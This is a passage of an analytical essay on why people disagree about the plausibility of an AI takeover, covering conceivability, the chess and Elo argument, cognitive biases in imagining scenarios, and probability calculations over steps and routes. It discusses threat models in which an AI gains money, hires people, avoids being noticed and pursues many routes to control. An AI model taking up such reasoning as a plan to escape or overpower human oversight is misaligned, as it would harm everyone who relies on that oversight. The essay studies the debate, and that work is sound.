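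Resistance would therefore have a better chance if it came early, while people still did most of the work. Jedlička thinks it may come early, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He says the belief that superhuman AI is close could cause enough upheaval to delay, redirect or prevent it, and he calls this a "social singularity". He doesn't claim to know which of these would happen, and he allows that a country might also crush the revolt and carry on developing AI.

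## Imaginable, possible, plausible and probable

Arguments about an AI takeover often end with one person saying "I can't imagine it" and another saying "I can". They might not even be disagreeing, because "I can imagine it" can mean at least five different things:

1. I can picture it.
2. I can't find a contradiction in it.
3. I can fill in every step.
4. I think the laws of physics allow it.
5. I think it is likely.

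Being able to picture something doesn't guarantee that it makes sense. The Penrose staircase is a drawing of a square flight of steps that keeps rising until it returns to where it began. It's easy to picture, but no real staircase could be like that, because each step would have to be higher than itself. You can also be sure of something without being able to picture it. Nobody can picture a polygon with 1,000 equal sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 999, but anyone who remembers school geometry can work out that its angles add up to 179,640 degrees.

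Failing to find a contradiction may only mean that you haven't looked hard enough. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1, which has 21 digits, as a prime number. Nobody showed that he was wrong until 1876, when Édouard Lucas proved that the number had smaller factors. For the next 27 years mathematicians knew that these factors existed but couldn't find them, until Frank Nelson Cole did in 1903.

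Describing every step of something doesn't make it physically possible. A novelist can describe a voyage at ten times the speed of light in full detail, but the voyage is still physically impossible. Many physically possible things will never happen. A well-shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but the chance is about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. You can also think something likely without knowing the details. If you pick 23 people at random, two of them probably share a birthday, though you couldn't say which two.

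"Plausible" usually means too likely to ignore, and "probable" usually means more likely than not. By these definitions, Christiano's estimate of around 10% for the next year makes a takeover plausible but not probable.

Most people can picture an AI takeover, if only from films. Nobody has shown that the idea is contradictory, and no known law of physics rules it out, but nobody can explain every step of how it would happen. The serious disagreement is about how much the missing steps matter and how likely a takeover is.

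### Conceiving of a whole world

Philosophers have long argued about how much conceiving of something tells us about whether it is possible. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, a paper on this question, quotes David Hume's view that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". Hume thought a mountain made of gold could exist, for example, because people can imagine one. But this is a very weak standard, since something is "absolutely" possible even if it could only happen under different laws of nature. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a careful version of Hume's idea, accepts that it doesn't work for physical possibility. We can conceive of something moving at a billion metres per second, even though that is more than three times the speed of light.

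In 2002 Chalmers distinguished two kinds of conceivability. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if you can't rule it out by reasoning alone. It is *positively* conceivable if you can imagine a situation in which it is true, and could keep adding details without contradiction.

An AI takeover passes the negative test, at least on first inspection. A sceptic who calls the scenario incoherent is saying that it fails even this test, and should be able to point to the contradiction. Steven Pinker comes close to doing so. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes him as saying that the concept of general intelligence is "meaningless", because a strategy is only intelligent relative to a goal and an environment. If he is right, "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, and neither do claims about what a superintelligence could do. The essay replies that we can compare how many different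 goals two systems can achieve in the same environment. For example, we readily understand the claim that humans can learn to do far more things than parrots can.

The positive test is harder to pass. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1993 that you can conceive of something if you can imagine a world that you think would make it true. He meant a complete world, with a past and a future, so imagining a single striking scene isn't enough.

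Peter van Inwagen argued in 1998 that hardly any far-fetched scenario passes Yablo's test. One of his examples, explained in Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, is transparent iron. If you imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up a clear sheet to a cheering crowd, van Inwagen says you have imagined a world, but not one that contains transparent iron. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) points out that the same scene would fit a hoax or a comic sketch put on by scientists. To rule those out, you would have to imagine the iron's structure in about as much detail as a physicist could.

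Many pictures of an AI takeover leave out how it happens. A newsreader could announce that an AI now runs the planet and be wrong, so imagining the announcement is not enough to imagine a takeover. A scene in which everyone obeys an AI's brilliant messages is also incomplete unless it includes why they obey.

Van Inwagen doesn't doubt everyday possibilities, such as that his table could have been two feet to the left. He compares our sense of what is possible to our sense of distance, which works well across a room but once misled people badly about how far away the sun and stars were. He also warns against treating the absence of a contradiction as evidence that something is possible. Suppose a map marks some uninhabitable islands, but not necessarily all of them. A sailor who lands on an unmarked island has no particular reason to expect fresh water.

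If van Inwagen is right, we may learn very little by imagining what a superintelligence could do, because nothing like one has ever existed. The same limit applies to a sceptic who says a takeover is impossible, since that is also a claim about something remote. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri note that van Inwagen says we can't know *whether* such things are possible, but argues only that we can't know that they are. So a sceptic could still show that a takeover is impossible, but would need to argue for this rather than rely on being unable to imagine a takeover.

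Van Inwagen's standard may be too strict. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* reports Heimir Geirsson's objection that the standard would rule out things we plainly know. To know that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, you would have to imagine the later course of world history and whether Jackie would still have married Aristotle Onassis. As a compromise, the paper suggests that we may leave a detail blank if similar cases give us reason to think something suitable would fill it. For example, you can imagine a tiger without deciding how many stripes it has.

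A good way to test a takeover story is to check whether people have done each step before. If an AI in the story pays a stranger to deliver a parcel, the stranger's name doesn't matter, because people pay strangers to deliver parcels every day. If the AI then runs a chip industry without human workers, the missing details matter much more, because nobody has ever done that.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

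People who called something impossible because they couldn't picture it have often been wrong. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected examples in "Hazards of Prophecy", a chapter of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, and blamed them on two kinds of failure. One is failure of nerve, in which a critic has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible after other people had already published the basic facts of aeronautics.

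A failure of imagination occurs when a critic reasons well from the known facts, but nobody has yet discovered the fact that matters. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know what the stars were made of. Within a few years of his death, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight with a spectroscope. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, mocked people who expected to get useful energy from atoms. He died in 1937, and five years later physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction.

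Either failure could explain why someone doesn't believe in an AI takeover. A person who accepts that superintelligence is coming and agrees with each of the three steps, but still finds the conclusion absurd, may have a failure of nerve. A person who has examined every known way for software to affect the world and found them all inadequate may be missing one that nobody has discovered. But the undiscovered fact could equally be an obstacle that the AI couldn't overcome.

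Clarke's less famous examples may be more useful here. In a talk from around 1970, he described the chief engineer of the British Post Office saying that Americans might need the telephone, but Britain had "plenty of messenger boys". He also recalled critics who said the car would never be much use because there were no roads outside the cities. They were right about the roads, but they didn't foresee that people who wanted to drive would build them. Someone who says an AI couldn't do much because there are so few robots for it to control may be making the same mistake.

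But Clarke chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he didn't count the times when they called something impossible and were right. His own forecasts also show that a forecaster can have too much imagination. In the same talk, he correctly predicted that people would read newspapers from all over the world on a screen at home. He also predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and that animals bred from chimpanzees could end the servant shortage.

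Arthur C. Clarke's best-known rule is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke added that in physics and mathematics "elderly" means over thirty. The rule would settle Geoffrey Hinton's dispute with Yann LeCun in Hinton's favor whatever their arguments, which is a good reason not to take it too seriously.

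### The trouble with a good picture

Being able to picture something doesn't show that it could happen. Since at least the 12th century, inventors have drawn wheels that they hoped would turn forever. In a typical design, weights hang from hinged arms that swing outwards on one side of the wheel. The weights on that side are farther from the axle, so they seem certain to keep pulling it down. You can picture every part of the machine and imagine it turning, but a real one soon stops. The other side has more weights, which balance the ones that are farther out. After a full turn every weight is back at its original height, so gravity has done no net work, and friction has used up some of the energy.

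Nobody has found a general law that rules out an AI takeover. The known limits on communication, computation and control rule out some methods, but not all of them. If there were such a law, a sceptic could dismiss every takeover story without finding the flaw in each one. The Paris Academy of Sciences did this with perpetual motion machines in 1775, when it stopped examining them because its members had a general reason to think every design was flawed.

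Details make a story easier to picture, but they also make it less likely, because all of them have to be right. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten work is about 35%. This is a fair criticism of any particular takeover story, but an AI that failed one way might try another. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 65%. The routes probably wouldn't be independent, though. If all ten depended on nobody noticing for a year, they could all fail together.

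### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The chess argument tries to avoid this problem by not describing a route. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did, by making the same moves. So an ordinary player can't predict its moves, but can still be confident of losing to it.

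Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program gets stronger, we become less sure what it will do next and more sure how the game will end. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong, stresses that this is *not* the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours. Applied to a takeover, the argument goes like this:

1. When skill decides a contest, a far more skilful player nearly always wins.
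2. You can know that a player is far more skilful without being able to predict its moves.
3. Skill would decide a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity, and the superintelligence would be far more skilful.
4. Therefore, the superintelligence would nearly always win, even if nobody can say how.

In chess, the Elo rating system puts numbers on the first premise. Each player has a rating that goes up or down with their results. If your rating is *d* points higher than your opponent's, your expected score is

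*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and you can expect to score 0.5 per game. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, so *E* = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 10⁻², so *E* = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula doesn't mention openings or tactics, and you don't need to understand either to bet on the stronger player.

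But chess ratings are calculated from thousands of games between players. There are no comparable contests in taking over the world, so we can't say what *d* would be for a superintelligence. The first two premises are quite safe. The third assumes that the conflict would resemble chess, where skill matters a lot and both sides start with the same pieces.

### Where skill runs out

In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with any opponent, however intelligent. Fewer than 6,000 positions can come up, and a child who knows a good reply to each of them can't lose. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* accepts this exception. It adds that someone who had memorised every possible game of chess would be just as safe against the best program, but there are far too many games to memorise. It predicts that a real conflict between AI and humans would be more like chess.

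That is probably right about the conflict as a whole, since nobody could list every option open to an army or a government. But parts of it might be much simpler. For example, if people find the only computer an AI is running on and unplug it, the AI can do nothing more, however clever it was.

Chess players can also test how far skill makes up for a worse starting position. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or free moves at the start. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. A program trained to play without its queen can beat most amateurs in fast games, but a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time ought to win. A program with only a king could never win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

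Skill can therefore make up for a surprisingly large handicap, but not for every handicap. An AI with only an internet connection would start without an army, a factory or a legal identity, and it is hard to say how many missing chess pieces that equals. But it could gain resources along the way by earning money and hiring people, so shogi, the Japanese form of chess in which players can reuse the pieces they capture, may be a fairer comparison.

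Skill also has limits in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones. No amount of intelligence would let an AI forecast the exact day of a storm a year ahead. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If you measured the whole atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately, the errors would need about ten more doublings to get as large as before, so your forecast would stay useful for about 20 days longer. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than this, so you would gain even less.

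A superintelligence might be little better than a good human forecaster at predicting exactly how a panic or a close election would turn out years later. But it wouldn't need a takeover plan that depended on such predictions. If it received enough information about what was happening, it could keep several options open and react quickly, much as sailors reach port by correcting their course without predicting each wave. Chaos is therefore a much better objection to long, intricate plans than to this approach.

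### "It would be smarter than you"

Sceptics complain that the other side has one answer to every objection. If they say that an AI couldn't get money or keep the electricity on, the reply is that it would be smarter than you, so it would find a way. This answer works equally well against good and bad objections, so we can't use it to tell them apart. There are also things that no intelligence could do, such as finish counting the prime numbers.

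*Set Sail For Fail?* takes the danger from AI very seriously but makes a similar complaint, that if we assume an AI will always find a way, there isn't much point in studying how it might win. The essay discusses a common example, in which people in the 10th century try to list all the ways to cool a room and don't think of air conditioning. It objects that air conditioning relies on physics that nobody knew at the time. We now have a rough idea of the laws of physics, so the essay argues that we are very unlikely to have missed any big regularities that an AI could exploit in a completely unexpected way.

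This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises, but knowing the rules doesn't eliminate them. The rules of chess fit on a couple of pages, and people who know them still lose to computers. The essay itself allows for surprises in software, where code can pass all its tests and still go wrong.

"It would be smarter than you" can be a legitimate answer to an objection, but only if "smarter" doesn't just mean "able to win". The person giving it should also have some evidence that more ability helps with the obstacle in question and hasn't stopped helping. The AI also needs enough resources to use its ability. It would help if the person could name an objection that the answer doesn't meet.

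| Objection | Would being smarter help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It couldn't find customers | Probably | Better salespeople already find more of them |
| It couldn't invent new machines | Yes, up to a point | Better engineers need fewer experiments, but they still need some |
| It couldn't talk one particular guard round | Unclear | Nobody knows how far persuasion can go |
| It couldn't manage without power workers | Not by itself | Something still has to do the physical work |
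| It couldn't forecast the weather for a date next year | No | Small errors grow too fast |

Being smarter might still help indirectly with the power workers, because a superintelligence could design robots to replace them. But that again raises the question of how long replacing them would take.

Sceptics also have an all-purpose answer, that people would find a way to stop the AI. They should have to support this claim in the same way, by saying which people would stop it, with what resources, and how they would know in time. People have stopped many dangerous things before, but never one that was better than them at planning.

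## Why two people picture the same scenario differently

Some people can think of half a dozen ways an AI might take over the world, while others can't think of one. Nobody has seen a takeover, so both groups have to judge its chances partly by imagining how it would happen. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s and found that it can raise or lower estimates for reasons that have little to do with the event. None of the experiments described here was about AI, so applying them to this dispute takes some guesswork.

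### Imagining an event and then expecting it

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

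Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Imagining the event seems to have been enough. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students that an illness was spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused tiredness, muscle aches and headaches, which are easy to imagine. Others read that it caused vague disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which are harder to imagine. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones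 thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

If takeovers work like illnesses in this respect, a sceptic who tries to picture one and gets stuck may become more sceptical, so "just try to imagine it" is a bad way to persuade them. But getting stuck is sometimes informative. An inflamed liver is hard to imagine however common the illness is, but if an experienced engineer spends a month looking for a way to do something and fails, that is some evidence that it's hard.

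In a 1991 review of this research, the psychologist Derek Koehler suggested a broader explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, you have to treat it as true for a while, and while you do, you look for evidence that fits it and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. People become less overconfident if they then have to do the same for the opposite outcome. Someone who has spent ten years working out how an AI could win, or explaining why it couldn't, has had a lot of practice at only one side of this exercise.

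*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) describes a similar effect for very unlikely events. In its two experiments, mock jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant said that a DNA match was a coincidence. They took this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Some of these effects are more dependable than others. In related studies, people imagine a childhood event and then say how confident they are that it happened to them. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, lists several such studies with conflicting results. For example, imagining the event significantly raised confidence in a study of 98 college students, but a companion study of 106 middle-aged adults found no significant effect.

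Imagination can also make people more accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study in which people judged the risks of Covid-19 better after imagining the consequences of infection and seeing the facts about risk. Those facts existed because health authorities were counting infections, but there are no similar data on AI takeovers to correct what people imagine.

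### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The most famous experiment on stories and probability concerns an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most people thought that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller *and* an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

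*P(A and B) ≤ P(A)*

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested students who had never taken statistics, graduate students who had taken some, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken a lot. On average, all three groups made the mistake, both about Linda and about whether a dull man called Bill played jazz.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". As Collins recounts in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, they gave each of 86 people a list of five statements that included only one of the two descriptions, so nobody had a reason to read one as excluding the other. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the plain bank teller, where 1 is the most likely and 5 the least.

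Tversky and Kahneman also ran this test with stories about the future, which are closer to stories about AI. They asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked others for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answers were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. Professional forecasters at a 1982 conference did no better. They typically gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, but a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

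Adding a cause to a scenario can make its outcome easier to believe. For example, "an AI gains control of a country after its government lets it run the army" may sound more likely than "an AI gains control of a country", although it can't be more probable.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people. One group guessed that about 10 in 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and another guessed that about 19 in 100 are bank tellers and feminists. But the effect didn't appear for a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18 in 100 people like him are Republicans and 15 in 100 are Republicans and artists, which is logically possible. An earlier study found the effect for James in some of its experiments.

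The wording of the question matters too. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites an error rate of 87% when people ranked statements about Bill, but only 22% in a study that asked them to imagine 100 people like him and say how many fitted each description. In the paper's own experiment with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced these mistakes about people's characters, but not in a game with poker chips, where participants could have calculated the odds.

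#### The weakest link

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) suggests that people judge a story mainly by its least plausible step and pay much less attention to the number of steps. A long story can therefore seem convincing when every step sounds reasonable, even if it has so many steps that at least one will probably fail.

They also expected people to give too much weight to dramatic turning points and too little to slow, gradual change. If so, people will overestimate the likelihood of a sudden AI coup relative to a gradual loss of human control. Lastly, they expected people to overrate events that have one good story behind them and underrate events that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. The same person could overrate a takeover after reading a well-written novel and underrate it after hearing a long list of far-fetched routes. Kahneman and Tversky called these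 ideas hypotheses and said that research was lacking, so the ideas are less secure than the results about Linda.

Kahneman and Tversky tested how people change a story. In one study, students read about a man who drove home by an unusual route and died when a drugged teenager's truck hit his car. They then completed the sentence "If only..." on behalf of his family. Many wished that he had taken his normal route. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, though this was just as true. People easily change something exceptional into something normal, which Kahneman and Tversky compared to skiing downhill. The reverse, going "uphill", is much harder. What counts as normal depends on what a person is used to, which may be one reason people with different jobs react differently to the same takeover story.

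### Splitting one possibility into several

A possibility also seems more likely when somebody lists the forms it could take. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

Doctors did the same thing with a description of a woman in an emergency room. One group assigned probabilities to two named illnesses and "none of the above", which got an average of 50%. A second group's list also named three of the illnesses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. Those three and the remaining "none of the above" came to 69%.

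Both sides of the takeover argument can use this effect, intentionally or not. Listing six ways an AI could get money will probably make it seem more likely to succeed, while listing six ways it could get caught will probably make it seem more likely to fail. Making such a list isn't necessarily a trick, because it might remind the listener of a real possibility they had overlooked. The experiments show that people give inconsistent answers to the two forms of the question, but not which answer is better.

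Splitting doesn't always raise the estimate, and the choice of examples seems to matter. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from disease less likely when the question mentioned untypical diseases, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, before adding "or any other disease". Most people would find Yudkowsky's molecular machines a very untypical threat, so his example may well have made his general claim seem less likely to them.

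### "How exactly would it do that?"

When a sceptic asks how exactly the AI would win, anyone who believes in the danger faces an awkward choice. A detailed scenario is more convincing, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, and the sceptic can attack whichever detail looks weakest. Refusing to give details avoids both problems but looks evasive.

In 2014 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, asked readers of the discussion site LessWrong for help with this problem. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* says that one can reason a lot about takeover without any particular picture of how it happens, but that better pictures would help people prepare and are "probably more motivating grounds for concern than abstract arguments". MIRI especially wanted ideas that relied only on technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years.

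The replies were mixed. One reader called it "a request for scary stories" and said a real analysis would begin with a couple of pages of assumptions about the AI and the technology around it. Another joked that in 1920 someone could have written a story about an AI taking over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The joke has a serious point, since cheap arithmetic did become enormously valuable but didn't make one machine the ruler of the world. A third thought that even implausible examples could help "less-imaginative" readers follow the argument. When somebody suggested that MIRI was collecting material for manipulation, another reader answered that governments also ask experts to describe possible disasters so that they can prevent them.

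Another reason for caution, unrelated to persuasion, came from a reader who pointed out that people who wanted to cause harm could also use a good suggestion. Writers who take this seriously will leave out the details that sceptics ask for, and sceptics can't tell whether those writers are being responsible or have no details to give.

Eight years later, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a fictional story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, to "stretch your imagination" and show how a very rapid takeover might look if it involved only known kinds of AI research. The title is a joke about Clippy, the cartoon paper clip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. The story, which also has an annotated version, became one of the best-known of its kind among people who worry about AI.

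Notes like these can show that a step resembles something researchers have done, but not that all the steps would happen one after another. Readers tend to overlook this if they judge a story by its least plausible step. Gwern cleverly avoids part of this problem at one turning point by listing several things that might have happened without saying which of them did. This keeps the story vivid without making it depend on any one of them.

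Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story, which they called "One Extinction Scenario" to make clear that it wasn't a forecast. They use an ice cube to make the same point as the chess argument. Anybody can predict that it will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

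The book became a bestseller and divided its reviewers. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found it clear and alarming, while *New Scientist*'s found it readable but thought the argument had fatal flaws. Scott Alexander, who shares many of its authors' worries, objected that the AI in the story becomes much more capable very suddenly. This is the same dilemma, since the authors included a story because readers want one, and the story gave even a sympathetic reader something specific to doubt. The ice cube example doesn't fully resolve the dilemma either, because we know that ice melts in hot water from having seen it happen many times.

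*Set Sail For Fail?* recommends leaving out whatever sounds most like science fiction. Its author found that people had written a lot about why an AI might turn against humanity, but very little about how it would win. The essay supposes that advanced molecular machines are impossible, that the AI can't rapidly improve itself, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It concludes that plenty of danger remains. Removing assumptions is a good way to find out which ones an argument needs, but some readers may then think that a real superintelligence would have the same limits.

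Sceptics have a milder version of the same problem. A detailed story in which an alert official catches the AI in time is more vivid but less probable than the plain statement that somebody would stop it.

### One route or ten?

Suppose that a route to takeover has five steps, and that each has a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones did. Every step is more likely than not to work, so the story sounds quite plausible. But the chance that all five work is

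*0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17*

Now suppose that the AI has ten routes like this, and that whether one works has no bearing on the others. Each fails with probability 0.83, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84*

If all ten routes share one of the five steps, such as keeping enough computers running, that step has to work (0.7), and then at least one of the ten sets of four remaining steps has to work as well:

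*0.7 × (1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)¹⁰) ≈ 0.66*

The more steps the routes share, the less it helps to have ten of them:

| Steps shared by all ten routes | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| One | 0.66 |
| Two | 0.48 |
| Three | 0.34 |
| Four | 0.24 |
| All five | 0.17 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how two careful people can disagree by a factor of five without either making a mistake. One person checks each step of a takeover story and estimates 17%. The other treats the story as one example out of ten and estimates 84%. They agree about every step of the story but disagree about how many other routes there are and how much those routes have in common, which they may never have discussed.

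When every route requires the same step, the total probability also can't exceed the probability of that step. Suppose a sceptic accepts everything in the example except that the AI could learn to do without human workers, which every route requires, and gives that a 10% chance. The total is then about 9%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 10%. Hearing about another way to make money online would therefore barely change this sceptic's estimate.

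Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead in the other direction. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that the estimate was wrong. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has probably shown some strength that will help him in the rest, so his chances at the later stages should rise.

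The same may be true of an AI. If the first step needs exceptional planning, an AI that completes it is probably good at planning, and its chance of success at each later step should be above 70%. If a single ability decided all five steps, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance for one route would be 70% rather than 17%. But a failed attempt would put people on their guard, so an AI that tried its ten routes one after another might find each harder than the last.

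### Jobs, and the word "intelligence"

People's work may affect which of these calculations comes naturally to them. Computer security specialists learn that an attacker needs only one gap, so they may start by counting routes. Laboratory scientists learn that an experiment fails if any part of it fails, so they may start by counting steps. Economists are used to considering how other people react. If one buyer suddenly wants a great many computer chips, the price rises, rivals notice and factories take years to catch up, so an economist may doubt that a person or an AI could grow very fast without meeting competition.

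The idea that people's professions shape how they picture the scenario is conjecture. It fits some cases, such as the argument over molecular machines between Drexler, an engineer who saw a design problem, and Smalley, a chemist who saw reactions going wrong. But Arvind Narayanan became known for his work in computer security and privacy, and he is one of the best-known critics of the takeover scenario. Yann LeCun once worked in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory, yet the two disagree almost completely about the danger. Even if security specialists are more worried on average, that might be because worriers are more likely to go into security. General outlook may matter more than profession, since forecasters who disagree about AI also tend to disagree about how fast the world changes.

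People may also mean different things by "intelligence". If you think of it as what an IQ test measures, a superintelligence sounds like an extremely clever professor, and a takeover seems unlikely because professors don't run the world. But IQ compares people with one another, and on the usual scale a score of 200 would be rarer than one person in eight billion, so the scale is almost useless for describing a mind outside the human range.

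Yudkowsky and people who agree with him mean something broader, the ability to work out how to get what one wants, which includes persuading people and planning against opponents. They are comparing humans with chimpanzees, not professors with plumbers. In their sense, "it would be clever, but not good at politics" is close to a contradiction, although in the narrower sense it describes many clever people.

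*Set Sail For Fail?* uses a definition somewhere in between: an AI that understands the world far more accurately than a person does, at least in whatever matters for competing over resources, and makes predictions at least about as fast as a person. It could still be very bad at unrelated skills, such as poetry. The essay adds that the AI's power would depend on where it was, and that a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything of interest.

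Two people with different definitions can easily talk past each other, and some clearly do. It's less clear how much of the disagreement this explains. Steven Pinker and his critics have argued for years about what intelligence means, with their definitions stated openly, and they still disagree about the danger.

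## What happened when the two sides tried to settle it

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about AI for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. The question was whether one AI project could start small, improve itself very quickly and become more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson thought that was very unlikely.

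Hanson's evidence came mainly from economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years while most people farmed, and about every 15 years once industry had spread. He thought AI might bring another jump in growth of that size. But no single farm or factory had outgrown the rest of the world in the earlier jumps, because good ideas spread and everybody needed things other people made. He distrusted new theories of growth that nobody had tested on familiar cases.

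Yudkowsky replied that human brains of much the same design had produced all those familiar cases, so the old trends might not hold once a mind could redesign itself. He preferred to reason about what makes intelligence grow. For example, human brains aren't very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest improvement in a mind can enormously expand what it can do.

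The two sides narrowed the question. Much depended on whether intelligence comes from a few insights about how to build a mind, which one team might find first, or from a large body of accumulated knowledge, which would be hard for one team to collect alone. But each side thought the other was relying on the wrong kind of evidence, so more of that evidence didn't help. They debated again in front of an audience in 2011 and still disagreed.

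In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing. If each knows the other's estimate, and each knows that the other knows, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Real people don't meet these conditions, but when a disagreement like this survives weeks of discussion, either the two people started from different assumptions or at least one of them isn't reasoning as well as he thinks.

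### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

Nobody kept score in 2008, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people and offered them money for being accurate and persuasive. Williams counts 89 superforecasters, with proven records of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. From June to October they made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained them, and discussed them in teams.

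The institute could not reward people in 2022 for the accuracy of their forecasts about 2100, so for the distant questions it also asked them to predict what the other participants would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This gives people a reason to think about other views, but it measures their knowledge of one another's opinions rather than of the future.

The table gives the median forecasts on AI, as reported by Hadshar, from the roughly 30 experts who specialised in AI and from 88 superforecasters.

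| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Some of the teams' arguments were about whether an AI would have any plausible way to cause a catastrophe. People with low estimates said that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. People with high estimates said that there were many possible ways and that an AI might need to succeed only once. This is similar to the disagreement over whether to judge the risk by the number of steps in one takeover story or by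 the number of possible routes.

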